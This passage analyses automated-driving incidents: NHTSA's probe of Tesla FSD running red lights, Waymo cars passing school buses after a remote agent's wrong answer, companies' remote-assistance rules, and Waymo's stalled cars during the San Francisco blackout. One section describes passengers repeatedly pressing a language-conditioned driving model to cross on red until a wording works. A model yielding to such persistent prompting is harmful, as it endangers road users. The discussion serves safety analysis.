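On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 cars and counts 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common allegations were that cars ran red lights at junctions or moved into oncoming lanes.

NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop fully at red lights, failed to stay stopped or misread the signal. It also had six crash reports that Tesla had to file under a standing order on automated and assisted driving. In each crash, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop.

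A car that stops at a red light and then drives through it has probably detected some reason to stop. It may have misread the light later, responded to a signal for another lane, or copied impatient drivers. NHTSA doesn't say which. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which a learned habit tied to that place or an awkwardly placed signal would explain equally well. NHTSA understood that Tesla had acted to fix the problem there, but didn't describe the fix.

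These counts don't give an error rate because owners don't report every violation, some complaints may be mistaken, and the number of red lights that FSD handled correctly is unknown. But the counts do show that the problem went beyond harmless rolling stops at empty junctions.

Because Tesla sells FSD as a system that needs an attentive driver, NHTSA treats the driver as responsible for obeying traffic law. Its investigation focuses on whether the software acts so unexpectedly that the driver cannot supervise it. If a car has waited properly at a red light for 20 seconds, the driver has little reason to expect it to pull away while the light is still red, and may have only a moment to brake if it does.

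NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) records that by December 2025 the evidence had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including how the software classified the signals and what it planned to do. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Such timelines could show whether the software misclassified a red light as green, which is a perception error, or classified it correctly and went anyway, which would suggest that the model had learned the wrong behaviour.

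Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company asked for more time. A keyword search had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) notes that Tesla still had 8,313 search results to review by hand, at about 300 a day. In March NHTSA extended the deadline for the crash timelines to 17 April. The investigation still appears to be open in December 2026. Up to mid-November, there was no news that NHTSA had closed it, upgraded it or obtained a recall. A separate investigation into how FSD copes with poor visibility is further along.

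### What Tesla claims about hand signals

Tesla said in its release notes for FSD version 14.2, from November 2025, that a more detailed vision network improves how the car handles emergency vehicles, obstacles and human gestures. The notes give no error rate, and "human gestures" could cover a pedestrian waving a car past as well as an officer ordering it through a red light. Videos of a Tesla moving after someone waves have the same weakness as Waymo's video, since the car might have moved anyway.

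The federal investigation is unlikely to fill this gap. NHTSA defined the alleged defect in terms of signals, signs, lane markings and railway crossings. It asked Tesla for a table with more than 30 entries for each incident. One entry records whether the incident happened at a railway crossing, but none records whether a person was directing traffic. A car that correctly obeyed an officer's signal to go through a red light could therefore be listed as an alleged violation, while a car that ignored an officer's order to go would probably not be listed.

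The investigation may also lead Tesla to train its cars in a way that makes them less likely to obey police officers. The easiest way to reduce red-light violations is to make the model less likely to cross on red in any circumstances, even when an officer directs it to. This could make the car safer at ordinary red lights, but Tesla might not notice the effect on obeying officers unless it tests scenes with officers separately.

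According to Digital Trends, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Highway patrol officers had closed the freeway with cones, flares and emergency lights after an earlier fatal crash. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged, but nobody has independently confirmed that the system was on. If it was, the car missed an order the officers had given with objects and lights, which should be easier to detect than a hand signal.

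### When the passenger says "go"

An owner's setting gives only crude control over a car. Researchers have also built driving models that take a spoken or written request along with the camera images. The model converts the words into numbers, combines them with its representation of the scene, and produces a path. Saying "turn left after the bakery" is easier for a passenger than finding the turn on a map. In a car like Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, words may be a passenger's main way to affect the driving.

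The training data can make such a model too obedient. One easy way to create examples is to take recorded drives and add instructions that match what the driver did, such as "turn left" where the driver turned left. Because every instruction is written to match the driving, the data contains no refusals. The model also needs examples in which a passenger says "go, I'm late" at a red light and the car stays where it is.

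A proper test would put the car at the same red light under four conditions, with and without an officer waving it on, and with and without a passenger saying "go". The car should go whenever the officer waves it on and wait otherwise, whatever the passenger says. Developers need to report both how often the car obeys the officer and how often it refuses the passenger when no officer is waving it on. Measuring only how often it followed instructions would reward a car that ran the light for its passenger, while measuring only refusals would give full marks to a car that never moved on red, even for the officer. Developers should also test a passenger who says "wait, I've dropped my phone" while the officer is waving the car on, because a passenger cannot cancel the officer's order.

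Some passengers will say something more useful, such as "that policeman is waving at you". This is a report of fact, like a remote agent's answer, so the car can use it as evidence. Suppose the software estimates odds of 5 to 1 that an officer is waving the car on, and passengers are ten times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. The remark then raises the odds to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%, which is still well below the 99.9% threshold used earlier. It might justify another look or a query to a remote agent, but not crossing the line.

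Even a model that usually refuses may comply if a passenger keeps asking. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the car to comply, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A passenger stuck at a long red light has time for 20 attempts, and a passenger who finds a wording that works can post it online.

This is a good reason to check the learned model's driving against a written red-light rule, as Aurora does. If the software that checks the rule doesn't receive the passenger's words, the passenger can still choose the destination, the route and perhaps a gentler ride, but nothing they say can lift the rule.

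## A remote agent's wrong answer at an Austin school bus

A driverless car should never cross a stop line because a passenger tells it to, but a remote agent's answer can make it do so. On 12 January 2026, a wrong answer from a remote agent sent an empty Waymo past a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The sequence of events is fairly clear from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

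At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

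Five human drivers passed that bus, so the Waymo was behaving better than the drivers around it until the agent's answer arrived. Those drivers may also have contributed to the agent's mistake. Other drivers' behavior is usually a good clue, and a string of cars passing a school bus suggests that its signals are off. In this case the signals were on, and all five drivers were breaking the law. The NTSB hasn't said whether the agent noticed them.

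### A false fact, not an order

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The bus driver can signal them to proceed, and so is an authorised person, much like the officer at the red light. The NTSB mentions no such signal. The agent in Michigan had no power to release the car and didn't try to. The agent only answered a factual question, incorrectly, so the car was still legally required to stay stopped.

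An order to pass the bus would have been easier to catch than a false answer. If the agent had replied, "The signals are on, but go anyway," a written rule could have blocked the message every time, since no remote agent may wave a car past a school bus. The answer "No" contained no order to block. Under a rule such as "when the signals are active, stay stopped", a false answer leads the car to treat the signals as off, so it can follow the rule as programmed and still break the law.

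The wording of the prompt can't have helped, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. An agent looking at the wrong vehicle would also have said "No". Two separate questions would have shown which fact the agent was denying, and a "can't tell" button, if there wasn't one already, would have given an unsure agent a better option. The NTSB hasn't reported what replies were available, what images the agent saw or how long the agent looked at them. A single still image could have caught the flashing lamps while they were dark, but the stop arms should have been visible in it.

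### The fault that Waymo had already fixed

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 that prompted the first federal investigation. A Waymo came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away along the full length of the bus's left side. NHTSA opened its evaluation on 17 October and thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

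Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses before, and many of those passes were in Austin. By early December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

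Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

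A ranking of rules can hide this kind of mistake. "Don't impede a priority vehicle" ranked above "stay stopped for a school bus", and as far as Waymo knows, that did no harm until a change elsewhere in the software brought the two rules into conflict. The order was clearly wrong then, because a bus that is loading children doesn't need other cars to move out of its way.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. On 2 December its safety board decided on a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. A few days before the filing, the company said it believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo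 to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

So the Waymo on East Oltorf Street should have had the fix for about two months, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the fix failed. The car stopped and stayed stopped while it waited for an answer, rather than driving off to make way for the bus. But the corrected software prioritizes staying still only for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and the agent had just told the car that this wasn't one.

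Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 20 cases by 6 January. The district then reported the case of 12 January and another two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations undercount violations. The first event Waymo traced to the recalled fault produced no citation, and the company found it only through its own monitoring.

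The number of later passes that involved a remote agent is unknown. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a minor blog whose writer read the agency's filing. The agents' role matters because Waymo can correct the ranking again if the software still ranks its rules badly, but another change to the ranking won't help if agents are supplying false facts. In December 2026 the query was still at an early stage, and the NTSB did not appear to have published a final report or named a probable cause.

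### A red light in San Francisco

In an earlier incident, in January 2024, a Waymo entered a junction on red. Templeton, who wrote about Waymo's 2019 hand-signal video, has attributed this to a remote agent's mistake. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024) is a copy of Waymo's crash report on what is almost certainly the same event. According to the report, a Waymo had stopped at a junction in San Francisco and then "started to proceed forward while facing a red traffic light". As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, which had already stopped. The car did not touch the rider or the moped, and Waymo reported no injuries.

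The narrative matches Templeton's case in company, month and type of violation, but it doesn't mention remote assistance, so it neither supports nor contradicts his explanation. Anyone who read only the crash report would probably guess that the car had misread the light. This limits the federal crash data as a source on remote agents. Waymo has told the Senate that it doesn't ask for confidential treatment of its crash narratives, but a public narrative can still omit why the car moved.

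If Templeton is right, both cars had stopped where the law required and then left because of input from a remote agent. Relying on that input was harder to justify in San Francisco, since detecting a red light is about the most basic thing an ADS does. An invariant like Aurora's, with no exception for remote agents, would have kept that car at the line, provided that the software used the car's own cameras to determine the colour of the light.

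### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies to ask what their remote agents do. Their replies are the fullest public description of remote assistance so far. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, by the company's head of government relations (Interiano, 2026), compares Aurora's agents to the dispatchers who already help human truck drivers. The table sets out the seven replies.

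| Company | What a remote agent may do | Direct remote control | What happens to unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | None | The truck acts on advice only if it finds a safe way to |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve unusual ones that the car proposes | None | The ADS can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | None | The ADS does not proceed if it detects a safety risk |
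| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | The ADS overrides it |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forward or back | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | The letter lists limits on remote actions but has no plain promise of refusal |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A 2 mph tool, unused outside training | The ADS can reject it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None | The ADS does not act on it |

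Most of these companies let their remote agents help a car but not drive it. Tesla is the clear exception. Its agents may take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles per hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a delay of 300 milliseconds as possibly enough to make remote driving dangerous. A car going 10 miles per hour covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla didn't disclose its own delay. Waymo has a much narrower tool, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward, at fixed steering angles, from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder.

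When a remote agent gives approval rather than advice, the car makes the proposal. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area stops, describes the situation and sends the agent a plan, which the agent can approve or replace. May Mobility's agents may approve choices that take the car "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". Of the arrangements described in the letters, this is the closest to a person authorising a departure from the normal rules. But the limits are May Mobility's own, and passing a broken-down van on the wrong side of the road might fall outside them even where traffic law allows it. None of the companies named anyone who, like the supervisor in German law, may authorise a car to break traffic law.

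Asking a remote agent to approve a plan, rather than answer a question of fact, lets the agent see what will follow from saying yes. The Austin agent may not have realised that "No" would send a car past the bus. The agent might have looked harder if the screen had shown the car's intended path running alongside the bus, with a button marked "approve". But someone who approves sensible plans all day can easily start approving them without much thought, and any agent with a long queue of requests has less time for each.

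All seven companies declined to disclose how often their agents intervene, so an agent's error rate can't be converted into a number of incidents. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. In a hypothetical case where agents answered one question every 10,000 miles and got 1% wrong, they would give 400 answers a week and make four mistakes. At one question every 1,000 miles, they would make 40. Waymo told Markey that the raw number of requests isn't material because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent replies. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers the cars use, and Waymo didn't disclose that number either.

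Markey's staff asked whether the Austin agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated pictures. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain the mistake. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The median one-way delay between a Waymo and its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, while a school bus keeps its stop arms out for many seconds. A much slower connection that morning could still have mattered, and the NTSB hasn't published the delay.

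### Does the car reject unsafe advice?

The senator's report concludes that every company promised its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin case casts doubt on the promise. It is slightly wrong about Tesla, at least as far as the letter goes. Tesla described a "safety envelope" around remote actions, with limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection, but it didn't plainly commit the car to rejecting a bad suggestion. (Markey's staff also sent the companies follow-up questions, so Tesla may have said more in reply to those.)

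The other companies did make the promise, and its scope depends on what "unsafe" means. The examples in the letters involve physical obstacles. Waymo cited a car that held off taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. Motional's example is an object in the planned path. A car can check for such obstacles without any information about traffic law.

There may have been nothing in the Waymo's way in Austin. It passed the bus without hitting anyone, and it would presumably have braked if a child had stepped out. In its recall report, Waymo made this argument about the earlier passes, stressing that the sensors for detecting people remained "fully functional while driving past a stopped school bus". If the promise is only that the car won't follow advice into something it can detect, the Austin case doesn't refute it.

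But that is a poor standard for a school bus. The law makes everyone stop because children run out from places where a driver can't see them in time, and sensors can't see through a bus either. The San Francisco case shows that the narrow promise isn't enough. The car detected the moped and braked as it should have, but the rider still fell because the car was already somewhere a rider with a green light had no reason to expect it.

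A car that also rejected unlawful advice would need its own assessment of the relevant facts. The main difficulty in Austin was that the car had asked about the same fact that would have shown the answer to be wrong. If the software hands a question over entirely, it has nothing left to check the reply against. Zoox made the boldest promise of the seven, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". To keep that promise, the software would have to retain its own assessment of the scene and compare the agent's answer with it.

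### Weighing an answer instead of believing it

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what such a comparison might look like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's own perception makes it 95% sure that the signals are active, and that agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time, whichever answer is right. The agent says "No". Write $A$ for "the signals are active" and $N$ for the answer "No". Then

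$$P(A\mid N)=\frac{P(N\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(N\mid A)\,P(A)+P(N\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}$$

$$P(A\mid N)=\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.05}\approx0.16$$

So there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are active, even though the agent is right 99 times out of 100.

Counting scenes gives the same result. If the car is 95% confident that a bus's signals are active in each of 10,000 scenes, and that confidence is accurate, the signals are active in 9,500 scenes and off in 500. Agents wrongly answer "No" in 95 of the 9,500 (1%) and correctly answer "No" in 495 of the 500 (99%). Of these 590 "No" answers, 95, or 16%, are about buses with active signals. A car that always followed its agents' answers would drive past all 95 of those buses.

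A car that weighs the remote agent's answer combines it with what the cameras already show. If the car instead substitutes the answer for its own perception, a "No" sets the probability of active signals to zero, however clearly the car can see the stop arms. The table shows the probability after weighing the answer, for several starting probabilities.

| Car's own probability that the signals are active | After "No", if agents err 1% of the time | After "No", if agents err 10% of the time |
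|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 16% | 68% |
| 99% | 50% | 92% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic, because cars tend to ask about scenes that are hard to interpret, and agents probably make more mistakes on those than they do on average. If the agent's error rate is 10% and the car began 95% sure, the agent is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Passing a school bus with its arms out is at least as serious as entering a junction without permission, so the 99.9% threshold used earlier for following an officer's wave seems reasonable here too. The car should go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. A "No" from an agent who errs 1% of the time can bring the chance that low only if the car was already about 91% sure that the signals were off. If the car was instead 95% sure that they were active, even two independent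 "No" answers would leave a chance of about 0.2%, which is still too high, and the answers of two agents looking at the same bad picture aren't independent.

If a car that is 95% sure would stay stopped whether the agent answers "Yes" or "No", the answer doesn't affect what it does next, and it is unclear why the car should ask. Engineers who want the car to weigh the agent's answer against its own confidence would have it send fewer such questions and request better evidence with each one, such as having the agent mark the stop arm on the image. The car could also just wait, since staying stopped behind the bus's signals is lawful and takes a minute at most, until the driver pulls the arms in.

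Waiting can cause problems too, because a car that waits for better evidence in the middle of a junction may block other traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wrote that he didn't know what Waymo's system does while it waits for an agent. He would count it as level 4, the industry's term for a system that needs no human to take over within its operating area, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting.

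It's also uncertain whether the Austin car substituted the agent's answer for its own perception. Waymo told Markey that its cars keep making decisions while they wait for a reply and can reject it, which sounds like some form of weighing. It also said the cars sometimes ask when they could confidently proceed, so we can't tell from the question how unsure this car was. If it had estimated only a 50% chance that the signals were active, properly accounting for the agent's answer would have cut that to 1%, and a car with a looser threshold than 0.1% would have gone. The fault would then lie in poor perception or a careless threshold. The NTSB hasn't published the car's own estimate from just before the agent replied, which would settle this.

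A reasonable argument for substitution is that remote agents need to be able to overrule the car. Companies employ them because people still understand some scenes better than software does, and a perception system can be very confident and wrong. Suppose a retired school bus, now a camper van, is parked by the road with its old stop arm hanging open. The car might assign a 99.99% probability to its being a school bus with active signals. An agent can see the curtains and the bicycle rack, but under the formula a "No" would only lower that probability to about 99%, and the car would stay stopped until someone came to retrieve it.

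A sensible compromise is to treat the two answers differently. The car can believe "Yes, the signals are on" outright, because that answer keeps it where it is and a mistake causes little more than a short delay. "No" allows the car to move, so the car should act on it only if its own cameras support it or if someone who knows what the car is about to do confirms it in a second, slower check. The camper van would then cause a tolerable delay of a few minutes.

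The same asymmetry applies to the officer at the red light. Suppose the car sees a false officer in one of 10,000 scenes, as before, and agents wrongly confirm one in 100 of those mistakes. Requiring the car and the agent to agree then reduces the error rate to one in a million, provided that whatever fools the car, such as a dark jacket, doesn't make the agent more likely to be fooled too. If the agent's answer instead replaces the car's, the only protection in every scene the car asks about is an agent who is wrong 1% of the time.

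## The San Francisco power cut and the backlog of confirmation requests

Having a remote agent confirm what a car has detected makes a wrong move less likely, but only if an agent is free to reply. In San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at once that some stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

A fire at a substation had cut the power to nearly a third of the city. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers of the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions.

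Waymo's software already had a rule to treat dead signals as four-way stops. But a car sometimes asked remote assistance to confirm before it crossed, Waymo explained three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in a spike, agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

No traffic rule required these cars to wait once the way was clear, unless an officer was holding traffic. The agent was only confirming that it was safe and appropriate to do what the law already allowed.

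### What happened that evening

The fullest account of the cars' behaviour is a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services in the state. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The company says they had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It had already begun returning cars at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities.

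It is unclear why the requests surged almost four hours after the power failed. At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, attributed the surge to the scale of the blackout by evening combined with the software's caution at fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Nightfall may also have contributed, because the sun sets shortly before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December and an unlit signal on an unlit street is hard to see.

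Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That was an average of nearly two per car, so when the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, it is counting stops rather than cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the rest, at least 63 stops, people had to retrieve the car by hand.

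Waymo objects that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and that some were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour. This is a fair objection, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate. Waymo could resolve this by publishing the number of confirmation requests and how long each car waited. In January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), it withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. It released that number three weeks later.

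*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The agency warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to report everything.

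People who phoned Waymo about a stopped car also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine. At the hearing, Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, said, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU.

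### How the queue grows

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that some experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests, which is plausible because a backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than they can be answered.

Suppose a remote agent can answer two requests a minute on average. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, a standard formula gives the average time between a request and its answer:

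$$T=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of answers the agent can give per minute, and $\lambda$ is the number of requests that arrive per minute. With one request a minute, a car waits an average of one minute for its answer. The average wait rises to five minutes at 1.8 requests a minute and ten minutes at 1.9. At two or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing while requests arrive at that rate.

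So a team of agents can seem to have plenty of capacity until shortly before it is overwhelmed. This fits Waymo's statement that the checks had worked well in smaller outages. A company can normally manage with few agents because its cars need help at different times. One broken traffic light affects only the cars that pass it, but a regional power cut makes cars all over the city request confirmation at once.

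Here is a larger example with invented rates. A fleet of 500 cars has ten agents, who together can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening the cars send ten requests a minute. Then the power fails, and the fleet reaches 100 dark signals a minute. If the cars ask for confirmation at one in five, they send another 20 requests a minute, for a total of 30, and the backlog starts to grow by ten cars a minute.

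It doesn't grow at that rate forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer isn't reaching new junctions and sending new requests. If $W$ cars are waiting, the other $500-W$ send $30(1-W/500)$ requests a minute. The queue stops growing when this equals the 20 that the agents can answer:

$$30\left(1-\frac{W}{500}\right)=20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W\approx167$$

| Minutes after the surge begins | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
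|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | about 4 minutes |
| 30 | 139 | about 7 minutes |
| 60 | 162 | about 8 minutes |

The queue stabilizes only because a third of the fleet is stopped in the road. The real effect would be worse, because the stopped cars cause congestion, which creates more situations where other cars need help.

The company could hire more agents, but it would need more than 15 in total to keep up with 30 requests a minute, and at least five of them would have little to do on a normal evening. Having the cars ask less often would cost less. If they asked at one dark signal in 20, the total would fall to 15 requests a minute, which the original ten agents could handle.

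Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that its fleet had more than 2,500 cars across several cities around the time of the power cut. Even with all 70 assistants on duty at once, there would be about one for every 36 cars. Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio.

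The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If three cars are waiting in the same lane, answering the car at the back first doesn't free any of them. He suspected that companies manage their queues badly, and that poor triage can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. His view of Waymo in particular was speculation, but the company has since told the city that it has created a triage-type system for operational problems.

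### Does a car stopped in traffic count as safe?

A car standing in the middle of a junction is stable and stopped, so it could count as being in a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of automation, should apply this term only to stops that are reasonably safe.

Smith's argument affects what companies may claim about their cars. Unlike a level 4 system, a level 3 system can rely on a human to take over when it asks. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the correct label for a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance when a human driver would not. On that view, a car that stays stopped at a dark signal until someone in Michigan replies still depends on a human, even though that person never touches the controls.

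A car sometimes has no better option than stopping where it is, for instance when its steering fails or the traffic ahead is jammed. A floor would still allow such a stop, but not the claim that it was a safe state. A car stopped in a traffic jam would also pass the comparison with a human driver, since the human drivers around it aren't moving either.

Waymo could reply that its cars weren't in a minimal risk condition because they were still driving, as a car waiting at a red light is, and nearly all of them later continued on their own. That is a reasonable description of a ten-second pause, but it is hard to defend when a car has been stopped in front of an ambulance for a few minutes. A time limit would make the distinction easier to enforce, and the CPUC's definition of a reportable stop already includes a limit of 120 seconds.

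Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, blamed Waymo's management. He told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

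The city's timeline supports him on the suspension. Firefighters had to move a Waymo near the burning substation soon after 2:20 pm, and dispatchers were phoning the hotline from about 3 pm, nearly three hours before the suspension. Waymo says it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic. Another reason to suspend the service early is that doing so doesn't empty the streets straight away. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, when Waymo had stopped taking bookings but its cars still had to get past the dark junctions or find somewhere to park.

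Koopman may be too generous to the software, though. According to Waymo's filing, the cars wait until an agent deals with their request. Engineers chose that behaviour and could have added a time limit, after which a car at a clear junction goes ahead under the four-way-stop rule, or pulls over if its confidence is still too low. A shortage of agents would then have made the cars slow and hesitant, but left far fewer of them standing in the road.

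Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", when it had few cars and an unnecessary question took a few seconds. The earlier threshold of 99.9% made sense in those conditions, but it drops to about 95% when an ambulance is stuck behind the car. Each car's caution was defensible on its own, but the loss from waiting also depended on how many other cars were waiting.

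This explains why the checks existed better than it explains why they were still in place in December 2025, when the fleet was much larger. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. She and Koopman want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could stop thousands of robotaxis when fire engines need the roads most.

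### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo has made two changes to address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and notify its cars. Jain said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

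The second change makes sense because most of the requests were about one shared fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car detects no lit lamp at a junction that should have one. On a normal day, the signal is dead in nine such cases out of ten, and in the tenth the cameras have missed a working light. Odds of 9 to 1 are too low to justify treating a possible red light as a stop sign. If dead signals are 200 times as common in a marked region, the odds there rise to 1,800 to 1, a probability of about 99.94%, which passes the 99.9% threshold without help from an agent.

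The calculation also shows how the change could go wrong. Power returns street by street, so the mark could remain after the lights are working again. The true odds would then fall back to 9 to 1 while the car still used 1,800 to 1, and it might drive through a red light that its cameras failed to detect. The mark also doesn't indicate whether a police officer is directing traffic, which is especially likely during a blackout. An agent who checked the camera feed might have noticed an officer holding the car back. Without that check, the car must recognise the officer and interpret the gesture on its own.

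There is little public evidence of how well the update works. Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco streets again since then, but these events did not test how the cars handle dark signals. Some ran out of battery in the gridlock of 4 July 2026 (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*), and others stopped in flooded streets in November (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

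The November floods suggest that Waymo has become quicker to take its cars off the road. It halted the service for a day when cars stalled in the rain, then paused it again at 4 am on 23 November, ahead of the next storms and after several days of talks with the mayor's office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is much closer to what Koopman had asked for, although forecasters can predict a storm days ahead, unlike a substation fire.

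## German law: the car proposes a breach and a supervisor approves it

German law requires a human decision when a driverless car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car stops and proposes a manoeuvre, and a person called the technical supervisor decides whether to allow it. Waymo's cars in San Francisco, by contrast, waited for a remote agent to confirm a movement that traffic law already allowed.

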